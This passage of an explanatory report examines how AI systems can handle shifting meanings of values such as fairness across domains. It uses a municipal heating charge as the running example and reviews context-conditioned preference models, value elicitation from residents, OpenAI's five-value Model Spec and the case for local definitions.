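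To test whether models use a stated context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 paired examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. Existing models did better with the context than without it, but did not fully use it. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on such examples outperformed GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama 3 70B. Those models are now old, and the researchers deliberately made the right answer easy to recognise once the context was known, whereas residents' remarks will seldom be so clear.

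Specific contexts also worked better than general ones. A stated criterion helped more than a description of the scenario, and a scenario helped more than a user profile that had to cover every question. The municipality's assistant would probably benefit more from reading "fairness here means that unavoidable costs count" than "this is about heating", but somebody would have to find out the criterion and write it down.

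A language model can write such a criterion. In *SPRI* (2025), a model drafts principles for a question, revises them after feedback, and then uses them to answer. This suits differences in how a value applies, because a capable model can account for facts such as old flats losing heat and tenants being unable to replace the windows. It is riskier when the value's meaning shifts, because residents have no say in the principles.

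*Beyond Preferences* (2026) derives contextual principles from annotators' stated reasons for preferring one answer to another, and general principles from free-text descriptions of how AI should behave. The free-text descriptions matter because comparisons can't reveal a value that every available answer already respects. For example, if none of the answers that residents compare recommends a flat charge, their choices won't show that they would have objected to one.

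### Asking the person

Asking people directly can settle what they mean, but a system must first know whom to ask and about what. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues looked for conflicts between people's choices and the reasons they gave. In the energy consultation, 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policy options, and 876 of them explained at least one choice. The researchers used the five values annotators found most often in the explanations: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

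To estimate a ranking from choices alone, they gave each value the total points that the participant had assigned to the options it supported. Suppose a resident gives 60 points to letting the municipality take the lead and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places. They assumed that all five values supported the first option and that only cost-effectiveness and nature supported the second. Cost-effectiveness and nature therefore each score 100, and the other three values each score 60.

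Her explanation of the first choice mentions only leadership, which conflicts with this ranking. The combined method assumes that the two higher values did not influence that choice and subtracts the 60 points they got from it. They fall to 40, and leadership ties for first with cooperation and self-determination. The method then puts leadership first because it is the only one of the three she mentioned.

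Two evaluators who knew the consultation then judged pairs of values for individual participants. Where the two agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the choices-only method did. This is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers had assumed that cost-effectiveness supported all six options, so the choices-only method ranked it first or joint first for every participant. A method that only counted the reasons did about as well as the combined one. The evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged, and no participant confirmed any of the rankings.

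The questioning strategy is to start with the participants whose choices and reasons conflict most and ask them whether the classifier has labelled their explanations correctly. The researchers simulated the answers with existing labels instead of questioning residents. The strategy did not clearly improve the classifier's F1 or the estimates of people's priorities more than choosing participants at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. One reason may be that it tended to pick people who had written very little. Their reasons gave hardly any ranking, which the method counted as a large conflict.

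A resident could confirm that her comment was about fairness without being asked what she meant by it, and the system could go on using the wrong definition. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio et al.) proposes, but does not test, a software agent that investigates why someone's estimated values differ from the rest of society's. The agent would ask concrete questions, such as why she voted for a particular comment, and could conclude that the list of values is wrong. This would take up people's time, and they might misreport their values to get the policy they want. The municipality's assistant could start smaller by asking, "Should everyone pay the same, or should people who can't insulate their homes pay less?"

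### A few general values and judgment

Most of these responses add local detail, but OpenAI has moved towards general values in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI (2025) described an earlier version as direct instructions to the model, followed by specific principles. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired most of the detailed guidance on style.

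The case for this approach is that nobody can write a definition for every domain in advance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge well where their instructions run out. A general value may also do less damage in a new domain than a precise one from the wrong domain. An assistant that had learned only to care about the people affected would have a reason to ask who lives in draughty flats, but one that had learned "the same rules for everybody" would not. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to those people's circumstances and following relevant social and professional norms. Some of the earlier evidence also supports relying on a capable model's judgment. In *MoVa*, for example, a prompted model often handled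 new datasets better than models fine-tuned on other people's labels.

Klingefjord and colleagues accept that vague principles could work if models already understand how values vary with context. But they object that nobody would then know which values a model was using, or whether they were the best ones rather than average or biased ones. OpenAI met a version of this problem in its own testing. The Model Spec should in theory be enough for grading a model's answers, but OpenAI found that grading was more accurate with a short rubric for each test prompt. The rubrics took some human effort, but they also let researchers check where models interpret the Spec as intended without help.

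The new version differs from the old in degree. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain as defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The Spec also limits the model's judgment. Under it, the model should not privately decide what people "really" want. It should raise considerations that might change their minds, but not treat its prediction of what they would decide as their decision. An assistant that followed this would tell an official that a flat charge falls hardest on people with poor insulation, then let the official decide.

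That still leaves the residents out, because the official gives the instructions. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and that it will share results from new training methods later, so it is too early to know whether five general values carry over to new domains better than detailed definitions do.

### Objections to local definitions

Local definitions multiply quickly. Ten labels in 20 domains would need 200 definitions, and any domain can be divided further, for example into heating for owners and heating for tenants. Pitis and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, a context can become so specific that it names the preferred answer. A municipality can limit the number of definitions by using the general one by default and adding a local one only where a test finds a difference larger than a preset margin.

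A second worry is that people will choose definitions to suit their interests. An association of villa owners, for example, would favor defining fairness in heating as an equal charge per household. Officials can make this harder by settling the definition before they calculate who pays what, and by publishing who proposed it and which residents they asked. Using only the general label "fairness" doesn't avoid the problem, because the association could still argue for the same reading, and tenants would have no written definition to challenge.

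Local definitions can also make an assistant harder to predict. Residents may not know which definition applies, especially to a policy in two domains, such as help with heating bills for people who must stay home during a lockdown. The assistant can state the definition it is using, but somebody has to decide what it does when two definitions conflict. Relying on a model's judgment isn't obviously more predictable, because people can't read the definition before the model applies it. A written local definition seems better for decisions such as a heating charge, where people need to know in advance how officials will treat them, but the effort of writing one is harder to justify for casual advice.

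### Which response fits which change

| Change | Suitable response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wording shift | Label some target texts and fine-tune the classifier, or use a capable general model. | Tested, mainly on social media posts |
| Frequency shift | Correct the classifier's scores for the new frequency. | Tested on other classification tasks; requires that people who express the value still write the same kinds of text |
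| Application difference | Keep the definition and supply the facts of the new domain, or have a model write principles for the situation. | Models' use of stated context tested on synthetic preferences; the match to elicited values is a proposal |
| Meaning shift | Elicit again and store a definition for the domain, for example with Moral Graph Elicitation. | Elicitation tested with people; the benefit to a trained system is a proposal |
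| Priority shift | Keep the definition and ask again for rankings or trade-offs. | Estimates from choices and reasons tested against two evaluators; questioning tested only in simulation |

When a decision is important and officials don't know whether the meaning or only the wording has changed, asking a small new sample of residents is safer than correcting the scores for a new frequency. If the meaning has shifted, the correction gives them a more accurate count of the wrong thing. If only the wording has changed, the new sample wastes some time and money but shows that the old definition still holds.
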